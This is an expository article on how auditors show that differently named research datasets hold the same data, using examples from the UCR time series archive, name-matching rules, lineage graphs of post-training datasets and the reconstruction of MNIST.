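# Proving that differently named research datasets are the same data

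## What it means for two datasets to be the same

Research datasets are collections of records that people gather for one study and then reuse in many others. A record is a single unit, such as a table row, an image, a time series, or a prompt. Datasets are easy to copy, so researchers frequently republish them, whole or in part, with or without changes, and often under a new name. Two names in a list of datasets may therefore refer to the same data. To find out whether they do, an auditor must first decide what counts as the same data, which is less obvious than it sounds.

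The UCR Time Series Archive, which a laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, started in 2002, contains 128 datasets that researchers use to compare classifiers, programs that sort each series into a class. Three of these datasets, PigAirwayPressure, PigArtPressure and PigCVP, come from the same earlier study, according to the archive's curators, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018). That study monitored airway pressure, arterial pressure and central venous pressure in 52 pigs before and after an induced injury, and the curators made one dataset from each of these vital signs. The original study was about detecting bleeding, as Swelam, Küken and colleagues point out in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of the archive, but the task in the archive's version is to identify the pig. Each pig supplies two training series (the first 2,000 data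 points from before the injury and the first 2,000 from after it) and four test series (the next two stretches of 2,000 from each recording), so each dataset has 104 training series and 208 test series.

The datasets PigAirwayPressure, PigArtPressure and PigCVP come from the same 52 pigs and the same recording sessions, with the same labels and the recordings cut in the same places. A method that does well on all three has therefore succeeded on only one group of animals. Yet a program that compared PigAirwayPressure with PigArtPressure number by number would have no reason to find a match, because airway pressure and arterial pressure are different quantities. The software library pyts also includes its own copy of PigCVP, and its *Dataset loading utilities* entry lists the same 104 training series, 208 test series and 52 classes as the archive's version. Most people would call that copy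 "the same data", but they would rightly hesitate to say so of the three Pig datasets, where "same" refers to the animals and recording sessions rather than the measurements.

### How one body of data gets several names

The simplest way for a dataset to acquire several names is through a re-upload. According to *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021), a set of 5,856 chest X-rays of children from Guangzhou, which Paul Mooney posted on the data-sharing site Kaggle, is called "the Kaggle dataset", "the Paul Mooney dataset" and "the Kermany dataset". Two papers that use different nicknames can therefore appear to have tested on different images. Datasets with different official names can also share data. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,034 public sets of medical images, gives the example of LiTS and MSD03,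 two liver datasets with overlapping scans. It also mentions BraTS, a brain tumour dataset that researchers have re-annotated and updated for a decade, so that one name covers several versions of the data.

A dataset may also get a new name when its file format changes. MIMIC-CXR is a large set of chest X-rays in DICOM, the standard format for hospital imaging. MIMIC-CXR-JPG contains the same images converted to JPG, and its documentation, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), states that the JPG set is derived entirely from MIMIC-CXR.

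Other datasets have separate names because curators selected or divided the same data differently. For the UCR archive's GesturePebble datasets, the curators kept only the z-axis of the three channels a smartwatch recorded. They then split the same four people's gestures into training and test sets in two ways and gave each split its own name. GesturePebbleZ1 uses everyone's first session for training and everyone's second for testing, while GesturePebbleZ2 uses two people for training and the other two for testing. The two Freezer datasets share a test set and differ only in how much training data they have. Relabeling the same data also produces separately named datasets. Worms has five classes, one for each strain of worm, while WormsTwoClass has only two, wild type and mutant.

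Merging data makes it even harder to say whether two datasets are the same. In 2003, two of the archive's curators filmed themselves either drawing a replica gun or pointing a finger. The resulting dataset, GunPoint, became one of the field's favourite test cases. Fifteen years later, Dau and colleagues recorded the same two actors again, pooled the old and new recordings, and made three more datasets from the pool, one labelled by action, one by year and one by actor. A single gesture from 2003 can therefore appear in four differently named datasets, labelled "gun" in two of them, "2003" in another and "female" in the last.

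A merged medical dataset may include another merged dataset. The dataset behind *COVID-Net* (2020), a program for finding COVID-19 in chest X-rays, combines five public repositories, one of which drew on X-rays that were already public. Its makers removed images that shared a source address. Even so, *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) identifies two entries with different patient numbers that both describe, in nearly the same words, a previously healthy 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1. The similarity suggests that the entries describe the same man but doesn't prove it.

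A derived dataset is one made from another by selecting, transforming, relabelling or merging data. Its publisher can release it without disclosing that it is derived. *DIPBox* (2026) reports a check of brain tumour datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which found that some of these datasets shared images even though none of their descriptions mentioned an existing source.

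### Relations between datasets

So far this is a heap of examples. A more orderly account comes from three researchers at Google, Lin, Alrashed and Noy (2024), in *Relationships are Complicated!*, who treat a dataset on the Web as a bundle of four things: its data points P, its origin O (the process that first collected the data), its schema S (the columns or fields and their types) and the website W that hosts it. They then define five relations between datasets with a common source:

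- Replicas have the same data points, origin and schema, and sit on different sites: P₁ = P₂, O₁ = O₂, S₁ = S₂, W₁ ≠ W₂.
- Versions have the same origin and nearly the same data points and schema: O₁ = O₂, P₁ ≈ P₂, S₁ ≈ S₂. The authors keep the word "version" for a labelled release and call a small unlabelled change a revision.
- A subset contains only those data points of a larger dataset that satisfy some rule, such as one region or one year: P′ ⊂ P, O′ = O, S′ ⊂ S.
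- A derivation results from a function that transforms or combines the data points of one or more datasets. Its origin O′ counts as new.
- Variants have the same origin and schema and almost no data points in common: O₁ = O₂, S₁ = S₂, P₁ ∩ P₂ ≈ ∅. Annual releases of one survey are the usual case.

The pyts copy of PigCVP is a replica of the archive's copy if its numbers are unchanged. The three Pig datasets are closest to variants, although that term is mostly meant for data that differ in time or place rather than in the sensor used.

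Lin and colleagues define origin as the original collecting, but their scheme gives a derived dataset a new origin even when nobody has collected anything new. Two datasets with different values of O can therefore rest on the same set of measurements. This is a problem for auditors trying to trace data back to its source, because they can't detect the shared measurements by comparing values of O.

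To estimate how common these relations are, Lin and colleagues ran a trained classifier over the metadata of 2.7 million datasets, using the names and descriptions on their web pages rather than the data itself. About 20% had at least one relation to another dataset. Of the relations found, 77.8% were replicas, 14.2% subsets, 5.2% variants, 1.8% derivations and 1.0% versions. The figure for derivations may be unreliable, because the classifier caught only a third of them in a set of pairs labelled by hand. The classifier also compared each dataset only with the 20 whose descriptions were closest to its own, and Lin and colleagues accept that they may miss a relation when a dataset's name changes a lot.

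### Identical data and equivalent data

The Google definitions use "P₁ = P₂" without defining equality. *Distinguishing Provenance Equivalence of Earth Science Data* (Tilmes, Yesha and Halem, 2010), a paper from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, examines what the equals sign could mean. It relies on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it afterwards. The paper uses the term broadly, to include even the compiler and the computer hardware.

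One classification has three grades of sameness. Two pieces of data are "perfectly identical" only if their contents, identifiers and provenance all agree. They are "scientifically identical" if their contents agree bit for bit, regardless of who produced them or how. They are "scientifically equivalent" if they are similar enough that an investigation would reach the same conclusions with either. If two laboratories independently produce the same file, the two copies are scientifically identical but not perfectly identical, because their provenance differs. Scientifically identical data are rare in practice, since few scientific processes can reliably produce the same bits twice.

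Their working example is ozone data. A satellite sends down raw measurements, a first program calibrates them, a second uses a lookup table to compute the amount of ozone along each orbit, and a third summarises each day. Suppose the ozone file for one orbit is missing, and the team has since reprocessed everything with version 8 of the lookup table instead of version 7. The new file covers the same orbit and comes from the same raw measurements, but it is not equivalent to the lost one. Rerunning the programs with version 7 should produce an equivalent file.

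Tilmes and colleagues admit that nobody can prove two datasets equivalent for every future investigation, so they define equivalence for a particular field and purpose. An incident at the UCR archive shows why the purpose matters. A researcher wrote to the curators, Dau and colleagues, because his accuracy scores for a standard method differed from theirs by as much as 6% on some datasets, although the method involves no randomness. Their data had been rounded to six decimal places and his to eight. A difference in the seventh decimal place is negligible for nearly any scientific question, but it mattered for reproducing a score on a small test set. A tiny numerical difference can change a prediction from right to wrong, and each prediction makes up a larger share of the score when the test set is small.

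Whether two datasets are equivalent is a judgement that depends on how they will be used, so two careful people with different purposes can disagree. An auditor needs to base that judgement on something that stays the same whatever the purpose.

### Four levels of sameness

Four levels will do that work here.

*Same bytes* means that the stored files match byte for byte, which Tilmes and colleagues call scientifically identical. The usual evidence is a hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data. For example, the research repository Zenodo lists a 32-character hash beside the 60.2-megabyte test file of TSML Archive's *IEEEPPG* (2024), and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare the two.

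Two files have the *same values* if they contain the same entries in the same fields once a program has read them. Differences in separators, trailing zeros and file format don't matter. Row order doesn't matter either, unless it carries meaning.

Two datasets have the *same records* if each record in one has a counterpart in the other that represents the same unit, even if someone has rounded, rescaled, compressed or relabelled the data. MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-CXR-JPG have the same X-ray records in this sense, and a weather table in Fahrenheit has the same records as its Celsius version.

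Two datasets have the *same underlying observations* if they come from the same act of measuring or recording, with the same subjects on the same occasion. The three Pig datasets are the same only at this level. GunPoint's 2003 and 2018 recordings differ even at this level because they were made fifteen years apart, though with the same actors.

The gap between the first two levels is the one that most often catches people out. Suppose, as an invented example, that two files each contain three airway pressure readings from pig 12:

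| Level | File A | File B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | `7.50,8.00,8.25` (14 characters) | `7.5;8;8.25` (10 characters) | No |
| Values | 7.5, 8, 8.25 | 7.5, 8, 8.25 | Yes |
| Records | Pig 12, airway pressure, first three readings | Pig 12, airway pressure, first three readings | Yes |
| Underlying observations | Pig 12's recording session | Pig 12's recording session | Yes |

The hashes of these two files would differ completely, and someone who looked no further would report two different datasets.

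Two files with the same bytes hold the same values, provided that both are read by the same rules, and two datasets with the same records hold the same observations by definition. That equal values come from the same records, however, is an inference, and its strength depends on how much the values could have differed. In the UCR archive's ElectricDevices dataset, 208 of the 7,711 test series have the same values as a training series. Most of them are days on which an appliance shows just two values, on and off, so Swelam and colleagues note that the matches need not come from the same household. Two pigs will not produce the same 2,000 blood pressure readings by chance, so a match there is much stronger evidence of a shared record.

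The reverse does not hold. Data from the same observations can consist of different records, the same records can have different values, and the same values can be stored in files with different bytes. Two datasets that fail a test at one level may therefore still match at the levels below it in the table.

An auditor can settle the first two levels from the files alone. The other two concern the data's history, so the auditor needs provenance and, if possible, the raw files, which are the earliest available files of a dataset, as its collector deposited them. It is good practice to leave raw files unedited. In the student database behind *A Calculus Gradient* (2026), a study of mathematics results at an American university, nobody edits the source files. Each is stored with its name and hash, and every later table builds on them. The earliest available files may already have been processed.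 Some donors to the UCR archive, for example, supplied series that they had already rescaled and had since lost the originals, so the raw files of those datasets are the rescaled ones.

Librarians made similar distinctions long before anyone audited benchmarks. One cataloguing model, discussed in *From manuscript catalogues to a handbook of Syriac literature* (2016), separates a work (the intellectual creation) from a manifestation (its physical embodiment) and an item (a single copy). The Library of Congress later used only two main levels, and *PAV ontology* (2013), which sets out a vocabulary for provenance, warns that separate levels can be inconvenient or even impossible to apply outside libraries. There is no natural number of levels, but four suit datasets because real datasets can match at one level and differ at the next, through a change of separator, rounding, or a choice of sensor.

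The claim that two datasets are the same data is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level. PigCVP and PigArtPressure share the same underlying observations but differ at every level above that. The copies of PigCVP in the archive and in pyts very probably contain the same records, since their names and counts match, but the counts can't show whether one copy has lost two decimal places. The claim should also specify its extent, since two datasets may share all their records or a tenth of them, and the fields it covers, since Worms and WormsTwoClass can have identical measurements but different labels.

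## Tracing a dataset's sources through names and documents

The 128 datasets of the UCR archive form 8,128 possible pairs, but most of them, such as a set of leaf outlines and a set of heartbeats, aren't worth checking. Before comparing any data, an auditor therefore lists candidate pairs, meaning datasets that might plausibly overlap. The auditor then traces each of those datasets from the published version back towards whoever first collected it. Comparing names is the easiest way to find candidates, while tracing a dataset mostly means reading documents.

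### Matching names

Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, used names alone to remove duplicates from a benchmark for programs that predict a number from a row of a table. They drew on several public collections, where the same data often turn up under different names, identification numbers or preprocessing. Their program treats two datasets as duplicates if the names satisfy any of four rules:

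1. Normalised match. The program puts each name in lower case, strips any number from the front, removes separators and special characters, and shortens repeated characters to one. `197_cpu_act` becomes `cpuact`. Two names that come out identical are a match.
2. Substring match. If the names have more than three characters and one contains the other, they match, as `housing` and `californiahousing` do.
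3. Fuzzy match. A standard Python tool, SequenceMatcher, computes a similarity of 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in the stretches that the two names have in common and T is the total length of both names. A similarity of 85% or more is a match.
4. Known aliases. Many datasets come with a list of other names, and the program runs the first three rules on those as well.

When two names match, the program keeps one dataset and discards the other. It chooses by an order of preference among the collections, and Landsgesell and colleagues call that order arbitrary. This left 104 candidates, of which the benchmark uses 101. A false match removes a distinct dataset from the benchmark. The benchmark ranks the models on each dataset and then averages the ranks, so a missed match counts the same data twice.

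All four rules can produce false matches and miss real ones. The normalised rule produces a false match whenever two publishers give different data the same name. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) combines 35 benchmarks for search systems, with 551 tasks in total. Some of these benchmarks name their tasks after languages, so the tasks called `en` in different benchmarks are unrelated. Tateno found 17 such collisions and left them out of the list of duplicates. Ignoring every two-letter name as a language code would have missed a real match, because `nq` refers to the same original dataset in all three benchmarks that use it. In total, 23 task names recur because the tasks share an original, but these tasks aren't simple copies. Some are different samples from the same original, and others are Dutch and Polish translations of it.

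The normalised rule also misses a pair when someone changes a word in the name. The UCR archive's FaceAll and FacesUCR contain head profiles from the same collection of photographs, but their normalised names are `faceal` and `facesucr`.

The substring rule is unreliable for names that contain common words. A file called `housing` could contain house prices from Boston rather than California, and ScoringBench has separate datasets called `boston` and `california`. Taken literally, the rule would also merge `houses` with `Brazilian_houses` and with `house_sales`, which begins with `houses` once the underscore is removed. All three are in the final list, so the program evidently doesn't follow the published description exactly. The rule would also miss some pairs, such as FiftyWords and WordSynonyms, two UCR datasets made from images of words in the same writer's manuscripts.

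Fuzzy matching is least reliable when a single character distinguishes one dataset from another. ScoringBench includes a dataset called `particulate-matter-ukair-2017`. If someone published the 2018 readings under the corresponding name, the two names would be 96% similar, although the datasets would have no readings in common. The rule would narrowly fail to match PigAirwayPressure and PigArtPressure, even though they come from the same pigs and recording sessions. Their normalised names, `pigairwaypresure` and `pigartpresure`, have 16 and 13 letters and share 12 letters in common stretches (`piga`, `r` and `presure`), so their similarity is 2 × 12 / (16 + 13), or about 83%.

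A list of aliases includes only the nicknames known to whoever compiled it, and a vague nickname can cause false matches. If "the Kaggle dataset" were listed as a name for the children's chest X-rays from Guangzhou, the program would match them with any other data that someone had called that.

ScoringBench itself may contain undetected duplicates. Its list includes both `Wizmir` and `weather_izmir`, names that suggest two copies of one set of weather records from the Turkish city of Izmir, but only the data or their documentation could confirm that. Similar names are a reasonable basis for checking a pair but a poor one for deleting a dataset.

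### Reading the documents behind 128 datasets

The UCR datasets FreezerRegularTrain and HouseTwenty both consist of electricity readings from REFIT, a two-year study of British households. Their names are not spelled alike, so finding the shared source requires reading about where the data came from.

Swelam and colleagues traced every dataset in the UCR archive through three stages: the study that produced the data, the construction of the classification task, and the division into training and test sets. Each stage has two fields to fill in.

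| Stage | Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Source study | Source publication | Free text, with the passages read |
| Source study | Original task | Real task; toy task; none |
| Task construction | Data origin | Measured over time; ordered in some other way, such as by wavelength; synthetic |
| Task construction | Label origin | Source's own task; recording attribute, such as date or device; identity of the subject or sensor; redefined by the archive |
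| Training and test split | Split provenance | Free text: who made the split, and by what rule |
| Training and test split | Leakage | Separated; concern; unclear; related periods; generated |

Leakage is a dependence between training and test data that lets a model score well without learning anything general. "Related periods" means the test data come from other days or windows of the same continuing process. "Generated" means the data are synthetic, so the question of shared subjects doesn't apply.

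PigAirwayPressure contains time series, and the original task was to distinguish recordings made before bleeding from those made during it. The archive's curators labeled the data by pig and split it into training and test sets. The leakage entry is "concern" because both sets contain parts of the same recordings.

A dataset fails on task construction if the source study had no task or only a toy one, or if the archive's label differs from the source's target. A toy task is one that researchers staged or simulated to demonstrate a method. The record includes where the data came from, but this doesn't affect the verdict.

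The authors accepted four kinds of evidence, and every value in the published audit has a tag for the kind that supports it:

- S, for source text, is a passage in the original publication, the archive's own documentation or a donor's notes, with its location and, for decisive claims, a quotation. Where a donor's link was dead, the authors looked for the page in the Internet Archive. If a link led to something unrelated, they recorded that as a sign of weak provenance.
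- D, for shipped data, is something that the auditors computed from the archive's files. They checked, for instance, whether the sizes of the training and test sets agreed with the numbers in the source study.
- R, for inference, is a conclusion that the auditors drew from the other evidence, such as which of several competitions a vaguely described dataset came from.
- I, for intended deployment, is a judgement about how people would use a trained model, for example whether it would have to cope with new patients or only with new recordings of familiar ones.

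The tags separate what a document states from what the auditor inferred from it, two things that are easy to confuse in a written history of a dataset. Someone who disagrees with a verdict can then see whether to look for a misread passage or a bad inference.

When the sources didn't contain an answer, the correct entry was "unknown" or "undocumented", with a note of what was missing. Swelam and colleagues treated a fluent but unsupported account of a dataset's origin as a defect. For example, the source study for OliveOil measured 60 oils twice each, for a total of 120 measurements, but the archive's dataset has only 60. These could be one measurement of every oil or both measurements of 30 oils. The documentation doesn't settle this, so choosing either explanation would be a guess. The leakage field is marked "unclear" for 65 of the 128 datasets, and "unclear" never counts as a pass.

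Missing information had a milder effect on the verdicts about task construction. Four datasets have an undocumented original task or label origin, and the authors counted them with the real tasks, so better documentation could add up to four failures.

### Agents as readers

Language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, did much of the reading. A script first filled in plain facts from the archive's web pages, such as the number of classes, and left blank anything that required judgement. An agent then followed the links to the sources, read them and drafted the entries. Its instructions were to quote the sentence supporting each claim and not to rely on what the model had learned about a dataset in training.

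A second agent reviewed the draft. It read all the listed references first, presumably so that the draft wouldn't influence its reading. For each decisive claim, it recorded whether it had confirmed the quotation, found a mismatch, found nothing, found a contradiction or found something the draft had left out. Two more agents, using different language models, then worked out every verdict again from the audit's records, and another agent reconciled their answers. The authors decided each case where the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence. If a dataset remained contested, they went back to the cited sources themselves.

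This design is good at catching isolated mistakes but less good at catching mistakes that several agents share, because a verdict they confidently agreed on needed no human decision. The two agents that rechecked the verdicts also worked from the records rather than the original papers. They could notice a verdict that didn't follow from its record, but only the reviewing agent, earlier in the process, could catch a false statement in the record itself. The paper gives no error rate for any of the agents, but the records, their evidence and each agent's instructions are published, so readers can check for themselves.

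### Different names, one source

The audit found that 52 of the 128 datasets fail on task construction. Swelam and colleagues sort the failures into four groups, with five datasets in two groups at once:

- In 13 datasets, the label is an attribute of the recording. ECGFiveDays contains heartbeats from one person, and the task is to say on which of two dates a heartbeat was recorded.
- In 14, the label is the identity of the source. The data in CinCECGTorso come from a competition about the location and extent of damage to the heart, but the archive's task is to tell four people apart.
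- In 13, the archive replaced the original task or defined a new one. HouseTwenty asks whether a stretch of readings shows the electricity use of a whole house or of its washing machine and dryer together.
- In 17, the source task was a toy. ShapeletSim hides one of two shapes in noise, so that methods which look for such shapes are bound to succeed.

The authors point out that an invented label doesn't make a task invalid, and they still consider the archive a reasonable way to compare algorithms. But a new label hides the data's source from anyone auditing its provenance. Someone who reads that a dataset is about telling pigs apart has no reason to look for a study of bleeding, or to suspect that two other datasets come from the same study.

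The audit's tables connect many of these datasets through notes such as "As PigAirwayPressure". Together with its notes on the splits, they yield families of names that share a source:

| Datasets | Shared source | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| PigAirwayPressure, PigArtPressure, PigCVP | Recordings of 52 pigs in a study of bleeding | Vital sign |
| AllGestureWiimoteX, AllGestureWiimoteY, AllGestureWiimoteZ | Gestures by ten people, collected to identify the user | Axis of movement |
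| FaceAll, FacesUCR | Head profiles of 14 graduate students | Alignment of the profiles, and the split |
| FreezerRegularTrain, FreezerSmallTrain | Readings from two freezers in one house | Size of the training set |
| Worms, WormsTwoClass | Recordings of worms' movements | Five classes or two |
| FiftyWords, WordSynonyms | Word images from one writer's manuscripts | 50 words or 25 groups of words |
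| DodgerLoopDay, DodgerLoopGame, DodgerLoopWeekend | Counts from one traffic detector | Label |
| BeetleFly, BirdChicken | A collection of shapes in 70 classes | Which two classes the curators took |

Datasets in the same family can be related in different ways. Worms and WormsTwoClass can have all the same measurements. BeetleFly and BirdChicken have a common source but shouldn't share any records, because one contains beetles and flies and the other birds and chickens. The freezer datasets and HouseTwenty come from the same study, but the audit doesn't establish that they come from the same house. A common source is a good reason to compare two datasets, but they may still share no records.

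The tables also suggest pairs that the audit doesn't explicitly connect. The audit traces Chinatown to pedestrian counts in Melbourne, and MelbournePedestrian to ten pedestrian sensors in the same city. The two datasets may overlap, so an auditor should at least list them as a pair to check, but none of ScoringBench's rules would flag them.

Other datasets in the same family can also supply information that one member lacks. SemgHandGenderCh2 contains muscle activity measurements from five people, labelled only by sex. To check whether the same people appeared in its training and test sets, the auditors used labels from a related dataset that identify each person. They found all five people in both sets.

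### Building a lineage graph automatically

The UCR audit covers one archive of fixed size. Training data for language models are harder to track because developers constantly build new datasets from old ones. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the sources of post-training datasets. These datasets contain the examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems after it has learned from a large body of general text.

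Their program produces a lineage graph, a diagram in which each dataset is a node and an arrow, or edge, runs from each source to whatever someone made from it. Starting from a chosen set of popular datasets, it works backwards to their sources in six steps:

1. Validation. The program takes a dataset from a queue, skips it if it has dealt with it before, and checks that it exists on Hugging Face. As the release date, it uses the upload date or the date of the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier.
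2. Retrieval. An agent reads the dataset's description and looks for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch these and remove clutter such as page formatting.
3. Source extraction. Several agents read the material and list the datasets that went into this one. They have to leave out datasets that the developers mention only as a test or a comparison. For every source, they record how the developers used it, how confident the agent is, and the evidence.
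4. Alias resolution. Another agent merges the lists and turns informal names into full Hugging Face identifiers, which consist of an organisation and a name. It checks these against the site.
5. Date check. The program deletes an edge if the supposed source is younger than the dataset made from it. It also deletes low-confidence edges that have no verifiable evidence, and sends uncertain extractions to a person for review.
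6. Recursion. Each source that remains goes into the queue, and the process starts again. A branch ends at a dataset that has no identifiable source or that came out before 2020.

Two of these steps can introduce errors into the graph. In the third, the agents choose among five kinds of relation, including copying the source directly, rewriting its questions, and having a stronger model write new answers. If a dataset is described only as "based on" another, the agents infer the relation from context or enter "direct inclusion" by default, so an edge with that label may not represent actual copying. The date check can also delete a true edge. Suppose a dataset was released in January and its developers added material in June from a source published in March. The check would delete the edge because the source is newer than the dataset's recorded release date.

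Li and colleagues started from 83 popular datasets, although the printed list includes `opc-sft-stage1` twice. The program found 430 datasets and 971 edges. Four large collections, FineWeb, xP3, the Aya collection and P3, together have 314 incoming edges, almost a third of the total. Mathematics datasets form the longest chains on average, because developers keep refining the same few sets of problems. The graph's website is hosted with OpenDataArena, a related project that compares the value of post-training datasets.

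### What the graph found

When two paths lead from a dataset back to the same source, its developers may have included the same records twice without noticing. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, a set of mathematics problems, includes both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which itself draws on OpenR1-Math-220k. Li and colleagues looked for records with exactly the same instruction, input and output, and measured a redundancy of 5.30%.

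The highest figure, 46.48%, belongs to open-instruct-v1. The graph has two paths from it to the dataset self_instruct, one direct and one through Alpaca, another set of instructions. These paths may not fully explain the duplicates, because the published path doesn't give the relation between Alpaca and self_instruct. If Alpaca used self_instruct only as a guide for writing new examples, that path couldn't have produced exact duplicates. This explanation of the duplicates is an interpretation of the graph, unlike the 46.48%, which was measured from the records.

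The graph also helps to trace contamination, the presence of a benchmark's test items in training data. Caco-1.3M, a training set for reasoning, doesn't explicitly include Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems, but two of its sources contain much of it: DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset has 79.48% of the benchmark, and Big-Math-RL-Verified has 57.97%. Through them, Caco-1.3M inherited 1,672 of Omni-MATH's 4,406 problems, or 37.95%. These problems make up only about 0.13% of Caco-1.3M's roughly 1.3 million records, so someone browsing the dataset would be unlikely to notice them.

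Lineage is most useful for tracing how problems entered a dataset. A search for matching problems could have found the 1,672, but it wouldn't have shown that they probably came through DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified. A developer who knows this can correct the source and warn others who used it.

### Can lineage replace comparing records?

Li and colleagues present lineage as an alternative to comparing datasets record by record, mainly because it is faster. Two datasets with common ancestors are likely to share content, and an auditor can find those ancestors without scanning millions of records. Li and colleagues also argue that comparing texts fails when someone has rewritten the records, whereas a documented link remains valid however much the text changes. This second argument is better, because if a developer rephrases every question in a dataset, an exact comparison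 finds no matches even though the new dataset still depends on the old one.

An edge in the lineage graph doesn't show how much material passed along it. DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset contains 3,502 of the Omni-MATH problems, more than twice as many as the exact search found in Caco-1.3M. Caco's developers may have left out the rest or reworded them, and the graph doesn't show which. Light-R1-SFTData also has paths back to Omni-MATH, one of them through DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset, but contains only 2.77% of the benchmark. For LIMO, which lies on that path, the paper gives a route from the benchmark but no contamination rate. Every percentage in the analysis comes from matching records, the procedure that lineage is meant to replace.

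Neither the paper nor its appendix reports what share of the program's 971 edges is correct or how many real ones are missing. Both could be estimated by checking a random sample of edges by hand and testing the program on datasets whose sources are fully known. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on their classifier of dataset relations and found that it caught only a third of the derivations.

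Li and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the program can't recover a source that a dataset's creators failed to report or deliberately concealed. The brain tumour datasets on Hugging Face shared images, but none of their descriptions mentioned an existing source, so they would look like unrelated originals in a graph of this kind. Lineage is therefore least reliable where an auditor has most reason to be suspicious. Although a common ancestor in the graph is evidence of possible overlap, the lack of one is very weak evidence that datasets are independent.

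To build a varied training set, Li and colleagues selected 31 datasets for which the program had found no upstream source, and treated them as independent originals. But three of them are called `nemotron_science_lf_filtered`, `GPT4-LLM-Cleaned` and `openr1_hard`, names that suggest they were made from existing datasets. A fourth, Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT, also appears in the paper's table of datasets whose sources intersect, with a redundancy of 19.89%, which contradicts the finding that it has no sources. None of ScoringBench's four rules would have linked `openr1_hard` to OpenR1-Math-220k, which is elsewhere in the graph, but a person reading the names would at least have asked whether the two were related.

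## Rebuilding a derived dataset from its raw files

A lineage graph can show that one dataset probably came from another, but not how much of the source the developers kept or what they did to it. An auditor who has the raw files can find out with a replay, which means repeating the supposed processing and comparing the output with the published dataset. Replay is the strongest form of tracing because a match on thousands of records is evidence regardless of the quality of the documentation.

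### The steps of a replay

1. Fix the version of the raw files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, released its collection of handwritten characters in several parts and editions between 1990 and 2016. The auditor should note which edition the replay uses and keep a copy.
2. Align the records by working out which raw record each derived record would have come from. This is easy if both files have the same identifiers. If they don't, the auditor has to match records by their contents.
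3. Propose a transformation. It may select some of the records, round or rescale numbers, recode categories (replace one set of codes with another), or resample an image or signal at a different resolution.
4. Fit the transformation on a few records, to find any unknown numbers in it.
5. Test it on all the other records without adjusting it further.
6. Account for every record left over, including raw records that should be in the derived dataset but aren't, and derived records with no source.

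The second and third steps depend on each other. Records are easier to align once the transformation is known, and the transformation is easier to guess once records are aligned, so auditors usually alternate between the two steps. Alignment can also be slow. According to *Alignment-Guided Largest Table Overlap Size Estimation* (2026), finding the arrangement of rows and columns that gives two tables their largest overlap is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every pair of large tables.

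### Why four matching values are weak evidence

Suppose a raw file contains the values 12, 15, 21 and 30, and a derived file contains 0, 0.1667, 0.5 and 1. The derived values run from 0 to 1, which suggests that someone subtracted the smallest raw value and divided by the range. A straight-line formula has two unknown numbers, so two pairs of values are enough to fix it. The pairs 12 → 0 and 30 → 1 give

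y = (x − 12) / 18.

The other two pairs test the formula, and both match it, since (15 − 12) / 18 is 0.1667 to four decimal places and (21 − 12) / 18 is 0.5.

Only two of the four values count as evidence, since the auditor used the others to find the formula. This kind of rescaling always produces a 0 and a 1, whatever the data. It also removes the original units and starting point, so quite different files can pass the test. For example, the values 2, 3, 5 and 8 give the same output with the formula (x − 2) / 6.

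Suppose an unrelated file has a 1 in 20 chance of matching any one test value. It would match two test values 1 time in 400, so an auditor who tried 10,000 unrelated files should expect about 25 false matches. With 1,000 test values, the chance falls to 1 in 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁰¹. This calculation assumes the values are independent, which is seldom true of real data. Neighbouring readings in a time series tend to be similar, so a thousand of them amount to fewer than a thousand separate tests. Even so, a match on thousands of varied values is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

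The transformation must also be simple compared with the amount of data. A formula with four adjustable numbers can fit any four records exactly if their raw values all differ, so a perfect fit to four records would not be evidence that the derived dataset came from those raw files.

### Rebuilding MNIST

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades to test image classifiers. Its creators made it from NIST's collection in 1994, but nobody kept a record of the exact processing steps. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) tried to recover those steps, starting from two paragraphs in a 1994 paper. Bottou had co-written that paper, but he had joined the project only after the dataset was finished.

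The published description of MNIST is fairly precise about which digits its creators selected. NIST had one set of digits written by Census Bureau employees and a harder one written by 500 high school students. The creators put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 with the employees' digits. They later cut the test set to 10,000 images, and the other 50,000 were lost. When Yadav and Bottou followed this description, their training set had one more zero and one fewer eight than the original.

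The description of the image processing is much vaguer. The creators shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and placed its centre of gravity in the middle of a 28 × 28 image, but they didn't explain how they cropped the originals or rounded the position of the centre. One clue to the missing details was an unusual resizing routine in Lush, an old programming system by Bottou and Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators.

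The first reconstruction behaved much like MNIST in machine learning experiments, but Yadav and Bottou couldn't reliably match its digits to the originals. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that two datasets contain the same records. Many people write similar 3s, so the researchers had to rely on the grey pixels that shrinking leaves along the edges of a black-and-white digit. They started with the lightest zero in each set and adjusted the centring and resizing until the grey pixels matched.

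After that they could match digits by distance. For two images with pixel values pᵢ and qᵢ, the distance is

L₂ = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Yadav and Bottou allowed for small shifts in position and found that the smallest distance reliably indicated a match. They then ran the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the items in two sets one to one with the smallest possible total distance. They used the worst matches to find what was still wrong with their cropping. They also explained the extra zero, which appears twice in NIST's collection. MNIST's creators had removed the duplicate, which would have left room for one more digit at the end of the set, presumably the missing eight.

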